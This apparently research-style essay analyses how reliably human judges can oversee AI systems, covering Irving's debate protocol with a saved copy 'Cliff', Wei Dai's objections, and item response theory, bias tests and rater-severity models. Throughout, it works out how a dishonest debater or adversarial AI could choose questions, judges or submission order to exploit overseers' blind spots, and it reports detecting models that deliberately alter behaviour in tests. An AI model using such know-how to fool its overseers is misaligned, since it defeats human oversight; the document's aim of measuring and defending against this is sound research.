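Even if everyone agreed on μ, Bob could not write down his set, because it has to cover every question that might arise. Letting him announce his choices during the debate would not work either. In the argument with 21 features, he could wait to see which feature the debate reached and then declare it one of his ten. The judge sees only one branch, so nobody would discover that he would have done the same for any of the other 20.

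Irving proposes to represent the set by a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. Once the debaters have the starting question, the developers save a copy of Bob in his current state.
2. Anyone can ask Cliff whether he rejects a particular question. The developers restore him to the saved state after each answer, so that no answer can depend on earlier ones.
3. The developers draw questions from μ and check that Cliff rejects no more than an ε-fraction of them.
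4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can overwrite an answer only if Cliff rejects the question.

Cliff's choices stay the same whichever branch the debate follows, and Alice can consult him and build her argument around the questions he would reject. The third step requires no human verdicts or ground truth, but the developers must be able to draw questions from μ. With ε at 1%, a sample of 2,000 questions should contain about 20 rejections if Cliff uses his full allowance and about 40 if he rejects twice his allowance.

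Cliff must decide about every question before he has seen Alice's argument, so to expose a false argument he must already have recognised which of the judge's errors it will rely on. Irving suggests that Cliff could instead develop gradually as the debate descends through the argument, but does not know how to arrange this. Developers cannot just give each branch its own share of ε, because the human may face overlapping questions in different branches. In the manuscript case, the evidence from spelling and from handwriting might both depend on where the scribe trained. Deducting that question from both branches' shares would count it twice. If the decisions were made separately in each branch, Bob might overwrite the answer in one and accept it in the other.

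### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many of the important questions have no known answers to compare with people's answers.

Irving offered two replies. The first was that more accurate answers are sometimes available at greater expense, for example from a team of experts with plenty of time. Comparing these with ordinary verdicts would give some information about ε, if μ is known. But the comparison would miss any errors that the experts share. If ordinary judges are wrong on 3% of questions and the experts make the same mistake on a third of those, the two groups will disagree on only 2%. If developers then set ε at 2%, Alice could still exploit the judge on the 1% of questions that both groups get wrong.

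Irving's second suggestion was for developers to increase ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then reduce it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing". The highest ε that allows useful work could still give much less protection than the human error rate requires.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a richer theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction. An ε measured on rested volunteers may therefore be too low for the same people at work, even on identical questions.

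Dai's other objection was that Bob may always have enough overwriting power to defeat Alice. Dai imagined replacing the human with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will halt, which no algorithm can work out for all programs. The debate is about whether one program, T, halts, and μ gives every program equal weight. The oracle's answers that are relevant to T make up a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Alice then loses unless she can settle whether T halts without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the starting question. In the version with Cliff he does, because the developers save the copy after the question is known.

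The manuscript example avoided this difficulty only because μ contained so few questions. With ten million equally common questions, an ε of 1% would let Bob overwrite 100,000 answers, and Alice would need at least 200,001 separate features. Limiting Bob to sets he can describe briefly would not help, since "every question about this manuscript" is a brief description.

This objection, which Irving's reply did not address directly, weakens the second suggestion. If even a tiny ε lets Bob block every argument, developers who tune ε for usefulness will end up with a value close to zero. They could instead measure ε within each subject, so that Bob could overwrite at most 1% of answers about manuscripts. But they would then have to assume that people err on at most 1% of questions in every subject, which is a much stronger assumption than a 1% error rate overall. A single blind spot that covered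 a whole subject would violate it.

### The claims a debater can reach

A dishonest debater needs only one wrong verdict. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. It argues that a protocol must be robust even in the worst case among the claims an adversary can reach.

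A claim is reachable if a debater can steer the debate to it from the starting question despite the opponent's best efforts. Write L for the set of reachable final questions and e(x), as before, for the judge's chance of error on question x. A debater who knows the judge's weaknesses can then secure a wrong verdict with probability

max e(x), over all x in L

This expression contains no reference distribution. However common or rare questions about medieval ink are elsewhere, a blind spot about them can decide a debate about software if a line of argument leads there, and is harmless otherwise. Researchers would therefore have to learn what L contains, which they could not do from a random sample of questions.

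Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries may reduce the danger. Suppose each juror is always wrong on 1% of questions and the jurors' blind spots are independent. A majority vote of three then helps as much as it did for the distractible judge, cutting the chance of at least one wrong verdict on 200 independent questions from 87% to about 6%. With 10,000 reachable questions, that chance rises to 95% for a jury of three, but it would be about 0.3% for a jury of seven.

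These figures depend entirely on jurors having different blind spots. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata expect majority votes to preserve any biases the jurors share, and leave open how much weight a juror's confidence should carry, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether juries should mix people with AI systems. Carro and colleagues tested several such designs with debaters who argued for fixed, assigned statements. They acknowledge that their results therefore concern average performance, not the worst case over the claims an adversary could reach.

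## Modelling how hard each question is

To work out how much an adversary could gain by choosing the questions, we need to know how hard each one is. Educational testers have a similar problem, because a score of 90% shows more ability on a hard exam than on an easy one. They use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that give the chance of a correct answer from the respondent's ability and the question's properties. Here, the respondents are judges, and a correct answer is a correct verdict.

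### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these models in 1960. It places judges and questions on one scale. A judge's position is the ability θ, a question's position is the difficulty b, and the chance of error depends only on the difference between them:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A judge whose ability equals the question's difficulty errs half the time. The scale's unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge one logit above the question's difficulty errs 27% of the time, two logits above 12%, and three logits above 5%. A judge one logit below it errs 73% of the time.

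Separating ability from difficulty matters whenever judges see different questions. Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted the Rasch model to an FBI study in which 169 fingerprint examiners each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Examiners who all scored between 94% and 96% differed substantially in estimated ability, because some had received harder pairs.

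### Two pools with the same error rate

Suppose a judge has a mean error rate of 10% on each of two pools of questions. Difficulty is normally distributed in both, with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits in the narrow pool and 1.5 in the wide pool. If ability is measured relative to each pool's average difficulty, a 10% mean error rate implies an ability of about 2.30 logits in the narrow pool and 2.95 in the wide one. The judge is therefore less likely to err on a question of average difficulty in the wide pool (5%, against 9% in the narrow pool), but the wide pool also has a tail of very hard questions that raises its mean error rate to 10%.

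Now let an adversary see 100 random questions from a pool and submit the hardest. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. So the steps are:

- Narrow pool: b = 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25, so θ − b = 1.05 and the error rate is 1/(1 + e^1.05), or 26%.
- Wide pool: b = 1.5 × 2.51 = 3.76, so θ − b = −0.81 and the error rate is 1/(1 + e^−0.81), or 69%.

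(Averaging over the luck of the draw, instead of using the average position of the hardest question, lowers the 69% to 68% and leaves the 26% as it is.)

A real adversary has to guess which questions are hard. If its guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with true difficulty, the question it picks will on average be only half as far above the mean as it would be with perfect guesses, at 0.63 logits in the narrow pool and 1.88 in the wide one. Putting those averages into the formula gives error rates of 16% and 26%. These are slightly too low because the true difficulty of the chosen question still varies around its average, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 logits in the narrow pool and 1.34 in the wide one. The error curve bends upwards in this range, so picks that are harder than expected add more errors than the easier ones remove. Averaging over this variation gives 17% and 31%.

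| Who picks the question | Narrow pool | Wide pool |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random draw) | 10% | 10% |
| Adversary whose guesses correlate 0.5 with difficulty | 17% | 31% |
| Adversary who finds the hardest of 100 | 26% | 69% |

The gap between the benign and adversarial rates therefore depends on how much difficulty varies and how well the adversary knows which questions are hard. The benign rate doesn't indicate the size of this gap, since it is 10% throughout. The bound Kε doesn't either, since with 100 questions to choose from it is 100% for both pools.

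Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a more informative limit in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, a study of tests of AI models. They prove that when a test's mix of difficulties changes, the measured gap between two models changes by at most the steepness of the performance curve times the average distance the questions move along the difficulty scale. The same argument applies to a judge's error rate. The Rasch curve rises by at most 25 percentage points per logit, so moving from random questions to ones at 1.25 logits can add at most about 31 points to the error rate, and moving to 3.76 logits at most 94. The actual increases were 16 and 59 points.

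The standard deviation does not fully describe the spread, though. Suppose 99 of 100 questions have a difficulty of 0 and one has a difficulty of 5. This pool also has a standard deviation of about 0.5 logits, and a judge with an ability of 2.30 again has a mean error of 10%. But the hard question has an error rate of 94%, compared with 26% in the narrow pool. The calculation above assumes that difficulties follow the normal curve even in its far tail, where a benign sample contains the fewest questions.

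### How widely difficulty varies for real judges

The wide pool is closer to the best-matched human data. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, collected 16,535 verdicts on 234 ankle X-rays and fitted a Rasch model. The participants, mostly medical students, were asked to say whether each film was normal and, if not, to mark the problem. The middle half of the normal films had difficulties from −1.48 to +0.41 logits, and the middle half of the abnormal films from +0.28 to +1.61. If difficulties within each group are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviations are about 1.4 logits for the normal films, 1.0 for the abnormal films and 1.5 for the whole set.

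The participants were trainees who received feedback after every case, so their ability was changing during the study. Overseers of AI systems may face a very different spread of difficulty, though nothing in the study suggests it would be narrow. Participants also found abnormal films harder, getting only 52% of them right compared with 76% of normal ones. Calling an abnormal film normal is the medical counterpart of a false acceptance.

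The participants did not seem to notice. They marked their answer as "definitely" right, instead of "probably", on 30% of normal films and 34% of abnormal ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Luby and colleagues found something similar when they compared examiners' ratings of difficulty with their model's estimates. Examiners tended to under-report the difficulty of pairs at both extremes, including those they did worst on. An overseer who escalates only the questions that feel hard could fail to escalate some of the questions they are most likely to get wrong.

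### Discrimination, guessing and slips

In the Rasch model, every question has the same error curve, shifted left or right. Allan Birnbaum's two-parameter model of 1968 also lets the steepness vary, through a discrimination parameter a that multiplies θ − b. If one judge errs half the time on a question, a judge one logit better errs 27% of the time when a is 1, 5% when a is 3, and 43% when a is 0.3. Hiring better judges therefore reduces errors only slightly on questions with low discrimination, which makes those questions attractive to an adversary who faces strong judges.

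The three-parameter model adds a floor c, the chance that a very weak respondent gets the question right by guessing. In 1981 M. A. Barton and Frederic Lord added a ceiling d, the chance that an arbitrarily able respondent gets it right. Written for errors, the four-parameter model is

P(error) = (1 − d) + (d − c) / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

The error rate then cannot fall below 1 − d or rise above 1 − c. For a judge, 1 − d is the rate of slips that skill cannot prevent. The distractible judge, who errs on 1% of verdicts whatever the question, has a d of 0.99 and finds every question easy.

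Fixing the floor c at 0.5, the success rate of a judge who guesses whether to approve or reject, would cap the error rate at 50% by assumption. When an adversary chooses the questions, the error rate can exceed 50%, because a judge taken in by a persuasive wrong answer does worse than chance. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, make the same point about language models, whose success rate can fall below chance when a wrong option systematically attracts them. They therefore leave c free, and found that fixing it at chance gave worse results than any other constraint they tested.

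Researchers disagree about how many parameters are worth including. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed language models' answers to eight safety benchmarks. They rejected the Rasch model on all eight because discrimination varied roughly tenfold between questions on the same benchmark. Adding floors and ceilings hardly ever improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. Sun and colleagues mainly use the one-parameter model, while Land and Bikel need the ceiling to find faulty questions. A model that fits well on average can still misestimate the adversarial error rate, because it can be wrong about the few questions an adversary would use.

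### Estimating difficulty from a table of verdicts

Researchers fit all these models to a table with a row for each judge, a column for each question, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a right or wrong verdict. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) calls such a table a response matrix. They then estimate the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For the Rasch model with a full table, they need only the number of right verdicts for each judge and each question. If 50 equally able judges rule on a question and 5 of them err, the log-odds of an error are ln(5/45) ≈ −2.2, so the question's estimated difficulty is 2.2 logits below the judges' ability.

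A table with one verdict per question cannot show how widely difficulty varies, because a judge would make about 100 errors on 1,000 random questions in either of our two pools. But if two equally able judges rule on the same 1,000 questions, they should both err on about 10 when all questions are equally hard, about 12 in the narrow pool and about 27 in the wide one. A modest amount of double marking can therefore distinguish the wide pool from the other two cases, though it could not reliably distinguish the narrow pool from one with no spread in difficulty.

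Verdicts alone cannot determine where zero falls on the scale, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every θ − b unchanged. Researchers choose the zero by convention, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. In models with discrimination, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination a gives the same probabilities.

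This matters when comparing ordinary questions with adversarial ones. Suppose researchers give ordinary questions to one group of judges and adversarial questions to another, then fit the two tables separately, setting the average difficulty to zero in each. The adversarial questions will look no harder, and their judges will look less able. To put both sets on one scale, the same judges have to rule on questions from each set, or the two groups have to share some questions, as in the X-ray study, where every participant first saw the same 20 films.

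Linacre (1994), in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability*, gives the standard error of a question's estimated difficulty as about 2/√N logits for N verdicts when judges split evenly, rising to about 3/√N when 13% or 87% of them are right. Estimating a difficulty to within one logit with 95% confidence therefore takes 16 to 36 verdicts, and to within half a logit takes 64 to 144. Linacre also suggests having at least eight right and eight wrong verdicts, which means about 80 verdicts for a question with an error rate of 10% and about 800 for one with an error rate of 1%. Once researchers have found the hard questions, they need fewer verdicts to measure them because judges split more evenly.

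One logit is a coarse standard here. The hardest question in the narrow pool had an error rate of 26%, and an estimate one logit too low or too high would put it at 11% or 49%. Educational testers can tolerate errors of this size because they mostly want to measure the candidates' ability. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated difficulties from samples of 30, 50 and 100 candidates and found them quite unstable, yet the candidates' ability estimates barely changed. Mistakes in the difficulty estimates largely cancel out over a whole exam, but they can't when an adversary submits only one question.

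Modern AI evaluation makes the problem worse because it has few respondents and many questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six language model benchmarks. They found that the classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that the faster ones could give unreliable results for individual questions when there were few respondents or their abilities were far from normally distributed. A panel of human overseers is likely to have even fewer respondents.

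Gaps in the table are another problem. In the fingerprint data, 4,907 of 17,121 responses were inconclusive, and Luby and colleagues treated these as missing at random in their Rasch model. They note that harsher scoring, such as counting inconclusive responses as wrong, generally makes more pairs look difficult. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) argues that skipped questions can make published error rates for forensic examiners misleading, and notes that examiners make more errors on the comparisons they rate as difficult. If judges also skip difficult questions more often, the recorded error rate will be too low, and so will the estimated difficulty of the questions an adversary would choose.

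### Questions that look hard by luck

Reporting the error rate of the question that appears hardest as what an adversary could achieve overstates the danger, because a question can appear hardest by chance. Suppose 100 questions are equally hard, with an error rate of 10%, and 20 judges rule on each. Any one question has only a 1.1% chance of collecting six or more wrong verdicts, but there is a 68% chance that at least one of the 100 does. A researcher would then report an error rate of 30% or more, although an adversary choosing among these questions could do no better than 10%.

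In the narrow pool, about 45 verdicts per question give a standard error of roughly 0.5 logits, which is as large as the true spread in difficulty. The estimated difficulties then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the highest of 100 estimates will be about 2.51 × 0.71 = 1.77 logits, which corresponds to an error rate of 37%. But half of the variance in the estimates is noise, so on average that question's true difficulty is only half as high, at 0.89 logits, and its true error rate is about 20%. The 37% estimate is even above the true error rate of the hardest question, which is 26%. In the wide pool, the same noise would inflate the estimate by only about eight percentage points.

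The remedy is to collect new verdicts on the selected questions and discard the verdicts used to select them. The error rate in the new verdicts is an unbiased estimate for those questions, though it may still be lower than the rate an adversary with better information could cause.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect for discrimination. They split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked those questions in the other. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% and 38% of their apparent discrimination. With priors that pull extreme estimates towards the average, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. These priors help with random noise, but they would also pull the estimate for a real blind spot towards the average if only a few verdicts supported it.

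Noise limits an adversary as well. If an AI estimated difficulty from the same 45 verdicts per question in the narrow pool, its estimates would correlate at about 0.71 with the true difficulty, and it too would reach only about 20%. It could do better by learning which features make a question hard, which would also let it predict the difficulty of questions nobody has judged yet.

### Wrong answer keys

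A question with a wrong answer key looks extremely hard, because every judge who gets it right counts as having erred. Suppose one question in 100 from the narrow pool has a wrong key and is otherwise of average difficulty. Its true error rate is 9%, so its recorded error rate is 91%, which corresponds to a difficulty of 4.6 logits. The mean error rate over all 100 questions rises by less than one percentage point, but the highest error rate rises from about 26% to 91%. A few wrong keys that hardly affect a benign error rate can therefore make an estimate of the adversarial one far too high.

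Land and Bikel measured how common such questions are among 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, four of which exist to test machine judges. They used the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Stronger models should do better on a question that is merely hard, but should disagree more often with a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling d set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and flagged the question if the zero ceiling explained the answers better.

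The method flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those analysed. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving out the subjective ones, 95% had a wrong key. One key listed as correct the statement that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. The method flagged 32% of the questions in one set of hard chat comparisons for reward models, but less than 1% in sets of school mathematics problems with definite answers.

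These percentages depend on another AI model, GPT-5.4, which combined assessments from several strong models to classify each key as right or wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 respondents hardly changed the ranking, but if strong models share a mistake, a correct key could still look wrong.

Land and Bikel acknowledge that their method for flagging wrong answer keys fails when weak models answer almost at random and strong ones converge on a plausible wrong answer, because a wrong key produces the same pattern of responses. A well-made deceptive question would produce this pattern too. Researchers who delete every flagged question may therefore delete the ones that reveal the blind spots they were looking for, so someone has to check the keys independently.

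Researchers commonly remove questions that every respondent gets wrong before fitting the difficulty model, because these questions have no finite difficulty estimate and do not help to rank respondents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped every question on which their models did not vary. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 questions on which all the models except the reward models agreed. The models were unanimously right on most of these, and Land and Bikel examined the unanimously wrong ones separately. Anyone who measures overseers should also examine the unanimously wrong questions separately, because a question that all judges get wrong has either a bad answer key or a flaw that a larger jury of similar people would also miss.

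Small panels make the check less reliable. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key, again leaving out subjective ones. This fell to 90% with 29 models, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. Most studies of human judges would not have 114 people answering every question.

### Skills that a single ability score leaves out

In the models so far, each judge has a single ability. In the Rasch model, a judge who is better than another on one question is therefore better on all of them. Stanford University's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the counterexample of an AI model that is strong in mathematics but weak in coding, so it beats a rival on some questions and does worse on others.

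Weak spots of this kind may not show up in the estimates at all. Suppose half of the judges are good at checking arithmetic, with an ability of 4 logits, and poor at checking sources, with an ability of 0. The other half are the reverse. Every question has a difficulty of 0, and half of the questions concern arithmetic and half concern sources. Each judge errs on 1.8% of one kind of question and 50% of the other, for an overall rate of about 26%. Each question has the same error rate of about 26% across the judges. A researcher who fitted the Rasch model would estimate that all judges are equally able and all questions equally hard, and would conclude that an adversary gains nothing by choosing the questions. But an adversary who knew which judge it faced could get an error rate of 50% by asking only the kind of question that judge is poor at checking.

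The problem would be visible in the individual verdicts but not in the totals. The Rasch model requires a judge's errors on different questions to be independent, given the judge's ability and the questions' difficulties. Here, a judge who errs on one question about sources is much more likely to err on another. Stanford University recommends checking pairs of questions for such leftover correlations. The check works only if the sample contains several questions of the same kind, so it could easily miss a rare weakness.

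*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) tests how much a second skill matters in practice on a large multiple-choice exam for language models, giving each model one ability for science and technology subjects and another for the rest. The two-ability version predicted about 700,000 held-out answers better than the single-ability version, by far more than chance could explain. It did so even though the two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, which most people would take as evidence that one number is enough. The average gain per answer was minute, so the second ability matters little to a typical user of the exam. An adversary, however, would look for the respondents and questions where it makes the most difference. Even at that correlation, one ability varies by about a quarter of a standard deviation among models with the same score on the other.

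Safety tests show much larger differences. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave 5,255 questions from the eight benchmarks to 192 language models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models' abilities on the benchmarks, and three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, and models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Human judges may similarly differ in severity, their general tendency to reject. A many-facet version of the Rasch model includes severity as a separate term.

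The study also used IRT to find models that were deliberately changing their behaviour in tests. A respondent who misses easy questions while getting hard ones right has an improbable pattern of answers, even if the total score is ordinary. When the researchers prompted models to be unusually cautious only on certain requests, this check caught at least 90% of the cases, but it also flagged 10% of unaltered models. The same statistic might identify an overseer with an unusual blind spot. It would not identify a blind spot that most overseers share, because the questions affected would count as hard.

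However, the respondents in this study were AI models taking safety tests, so the results show which questions are hard for models, not for the people who oversee them. Repeating the study with people would be expensive, because measuring the difficulty of 5,000 questions at 30 verdicts each would take about 150,000 verdicts, roughly nine times as many as the X-ray study collected.

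## Modelling which judges err on which questions

In the example where half the judges could check only arithmetic and the other half only sources, their weaknesses cancelled out in the totals. A researcher who knew which judges were in which half could have found the weaknesses by comparing the halves question by question. Educational testers routinely make this comparison to check that exam questions do not put one group of candidates at an unfair disadvantage. They are looking for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a question is harder for one group than for another of "approximately equal knowledge and skill" (Educational Testing Service, *A DIF Primer*, 2003). An adversary can exploit DIF if it knows or can influence which judge will see which question.

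### Harder at equal ability

A question shows DIF when the gap between two groups' error rates on it differs from what their abilities predict, so a gap in average performance is not enough. Suppose experienced reviewers are one logit more able than new ones. On a question that experienced reviewers get wrong 5% of the time, the Rasch model predicts that new reviewers will err about 12% of the time. If they do, the question shows no DIF. If they err 30% of the time, it shows DIF, because it is a little over one logit harder for them than their lower ability explains.

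DIF is uniform if the extra difficulty, in logits, is the same at every level of ability, and non-uniform if it grows, shrinks or changes direction as ability rises. For example, a misleading technical argument might fool strong judges but have no effect on weak ones, who cannot follow it.

A question can show DIF and still be fair. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. Nurses may do better than engineers of equal overall ability on a question about drug doses because they know more about drugs. Exam boards care a great deal about whether a question is fair, but this matters less for oversight, because an adversary can exploit the engineers' weakness either way.

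### Testing a single question

The most common test comes from medical statistics. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel devised it in 1959 for studies of disease, and Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, applied it to exam questions. It sorts people into bands of similar ability, usually by total score, and compares the groups within each band. Suppose 400 judges rule on one question, with 100 from each group in each band:

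| Ability band | Group A right | Group A wrong | Group B right | Group B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 80 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Upper | 90 | 10 | 78 | 22 |

In the lower band, group A's odds of being right are 80/20 and group B's are 60/40, so the odds ratio is 2.67. In the upper band it is 2.54. The Mantel–Haenszel formula combines the two. For each band, it multiplies A's right verdicts by B's wrong ones and divides by the number of judges in the band, then does the same for A's wrong verdicts and B's right ones:

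common odds ratio = (80×40/200 + 90×22/200) / (20×60/200 + 10×78/200) = 25.9 / 9.9 ≈ 2.6

The odds of being right are 2.6 times as high for judges in group A as for equally able judges in group B, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 4.3. A ratio of 1 would mean no differential item functioning (DIF) on average.

ETS converts this ratio to its delta scale by multiplying the ratio's natural logarithm by −2.35, which gives −2.3. The minus sign means the question is harder for group B. ETS puts a question in category C, its most serious, if delta's absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1, and this question meets both conditions. According to Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, part of the manual for a Rasch analysis program, the category starts at 0.64 logits. The effect here is 0.96 logits.

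For judges of AI systems, this threshold may be too lenient. An extra 0.64 logits of difficulty raises an error rate from 10% to 17%. One such question hardly affects a candidate's total on a long exam, but an adversary could submit that kind of question every time. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, also found that the category C rule often has low detection rates even in large samples, and panels of overseers will usually be small. With 100 judges instead of 400 and the same proportions, the difference would not be statistically significant on the Mantel–Haenszel test.

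It can also miss non-uniform DIF of any size. Suppose that in the lower band 60 judges in group A and 70 in group B are right, and in the upper band 90 in group A and 80 in group B. The common odds ratio is then exactly 1, although the question is easier for group B's weaker judges than for group A's, and harder for its stronger ones. Penfield (2003), in *Applying the Breslow-Day Test of Trend in Odds Ratio Heterogeneity*, adds a second test that checks whether the odds ratio rises or falls with ability. In simulations, the two tests together detected DIF well without too many false alarms.

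Logistic regression handles both kinds of DIF in one model:

log-odds of a right verdict = β₀ + β₁·(ability) + β₂·(group) + β₃·(ability × group)

There is no DIF if β₂ and β₃ are both zero, uniform DIF if only β₂ is non-zero, and non-uniform DIF if β₃ is non-zero. With the lower band and group A coded as 0 and the upper band and group B coded as 1, fitting the model to the 400 judges in the table gives a β₂ of −0.98 and a β₃ of 0.05, so the DIF is almost perfectly uniform. The example that the Mantel–Haenszel test missed has a β₂ of 0.44 and a β₃ of −1.25, so its DIF is non-uniform.

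Frederic Lord's chi-square test starts from the item response models instead. Researchers fit the model to each group separately, put the results on a common scale, and ask whether the question's parameters differ by more than sampling error. With difficulty as the only parameter, the statistic is

χ² = (b_A − b_B)² / (SE_A² + SE_B²)

If a question is one logit harder for group B and each group's difficulty estimate has a standard error of 0.25, χ² is 8, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test for models with discrimination or guessing parameters works the same way but also allows for correlations between the errors in the estimates. *DIF detection*, a comparison of methods, reports that the square root of this one-parameter statistic is more sensitive than the Mantel–Haenszel test when the groups are of equal ability. When the groups differ in ability, it recommends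 first selecting matched samples.

All these tests require the researcher to define the groups in advance, but an adversary may exploit a difference between judges that nobody recorded, such as whether they open the sources. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* avoids this by clustering people who label racist texts according to the labels they give. This method needs many verdicts on the same questions, and judges who share a weakness that affects few questions may not differ enough from others in their verdicts to form a cluster.

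### Severity

Two equally skilled judges may also differ in severity. To estimate this, the many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, puts the quality of the work under review on the scale:

log [P(score k) / P(score k−1)] = q − c − s − t_k

Here q is the quality of the output, c is how demanding the criterion is (accuracy may be harder to score well on than readability), s is the judge's severity, and t_k is how hard it is to move from score k−1 to score k.

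For a plain choice between approving and rejecting, we can set c and t to zero. If right answers have a q of 2 and wrong answers a q of −2, a judge of average severity (s = 0) approves 12% of wrong answers and rejects 12% of right ones. A lenient judge (s = −1) approves 27% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, while a strict judge (s = 1) approves 5% of wrong answers and rejects 27% of right ones. On a benign sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the lenient and strict judges have the same error rate, 16%. But an adversary who submits only wrong answers will succeed more than five times as often with the lenient judge as with the strict one.

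The model assumes that judges differ only in severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the model treats every judge as competent, however much their pass rates vary. A judge who approved answers by tossing a coin would have moderate severity but no skill. Some later models therefore add a discrimination parameter for each judge, which measures how well the judge can tell good work from bad.

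Even that leaves out blind spots, because it describes each judge in the same way for every question. To include them, researchers add a judge-by-question interaction, m, for each pair of judge and question:

log-odds of approval = q − s − m

If an average judge has an m of −3 on wrong answers with fabricated sources, that judge's chance of approving one rises from 12% to 73%. The same judge may have an m of zero on everything else.

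These interactions are hard to estimate. If each judge gives one verdict on each question, a model with a separate m for every judge-question pair can fit any table of verdicts perfectly, so it explains nothing. Researchers can instead estimate one m for a whole kind of question, or have judges score each output on several criteria. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, use several criteria and separate a judge's bias on one criterion from the same judge's bias towards one piece of work. They assume that a judge's biases towards pieces of work follow a normal distribution centred on zero. This makes the estimates more stable, but a normal distribution makes rare, extreme blind spots improbable.

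Mignemi and colleagues also let a score depend on the quality of the work the judge saw just before, since people may compare the two. An AI that controlled the order of its submissions could exploit this, perhaps by putting a flawed output after an obviously worse one.

### What the models found in real ratings

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) fits a many-facet model to ratings that OpenAI collected for research on training AI systems from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four seven-point scales. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models but also human writers. When two raters scored the same summary, they gave it the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe.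 One of the severe raters also tended to give scores in the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for differences in how harshly raters scored changed the ranking. On the raw scores, the best model was T5, which had learned from example summaries rather than human feedback. After adjustment, two models that OpenAI had trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that lenient raters had raised some sources' scores and harsh raters had lowered others'.

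We have some reason to doubt this explanation. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally harsh to every source would have lowered all their scores together. A change in the ranking suggests an interaction between rater and source, with raters harsher to some sources than to others, and the same rater's estimated severity did vary between sources. But many of those estimates came from small samples. A joint model of all the sources could not be estimated, so each source had its own model, and the ranking depends on whether the separate scales are comparable. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept.

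Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used a larger data set and linked its raters more carefully. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments on ten criteria, from disrespect to calls for genocide. Each person labelled 26 comments, including six from a common reference set, which made it possible to put everyone's severity on one scale. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, so the differences between people were mostly real and not noise.

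In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) placed nine language models on this human scale. They fixed each comment's hatefulness and each criterion's difficulty at the values estimated from people, then estimated only how the models used the scale. All nine had a lower severity than the median person, which here means they were more likely to call a given comment hateful.

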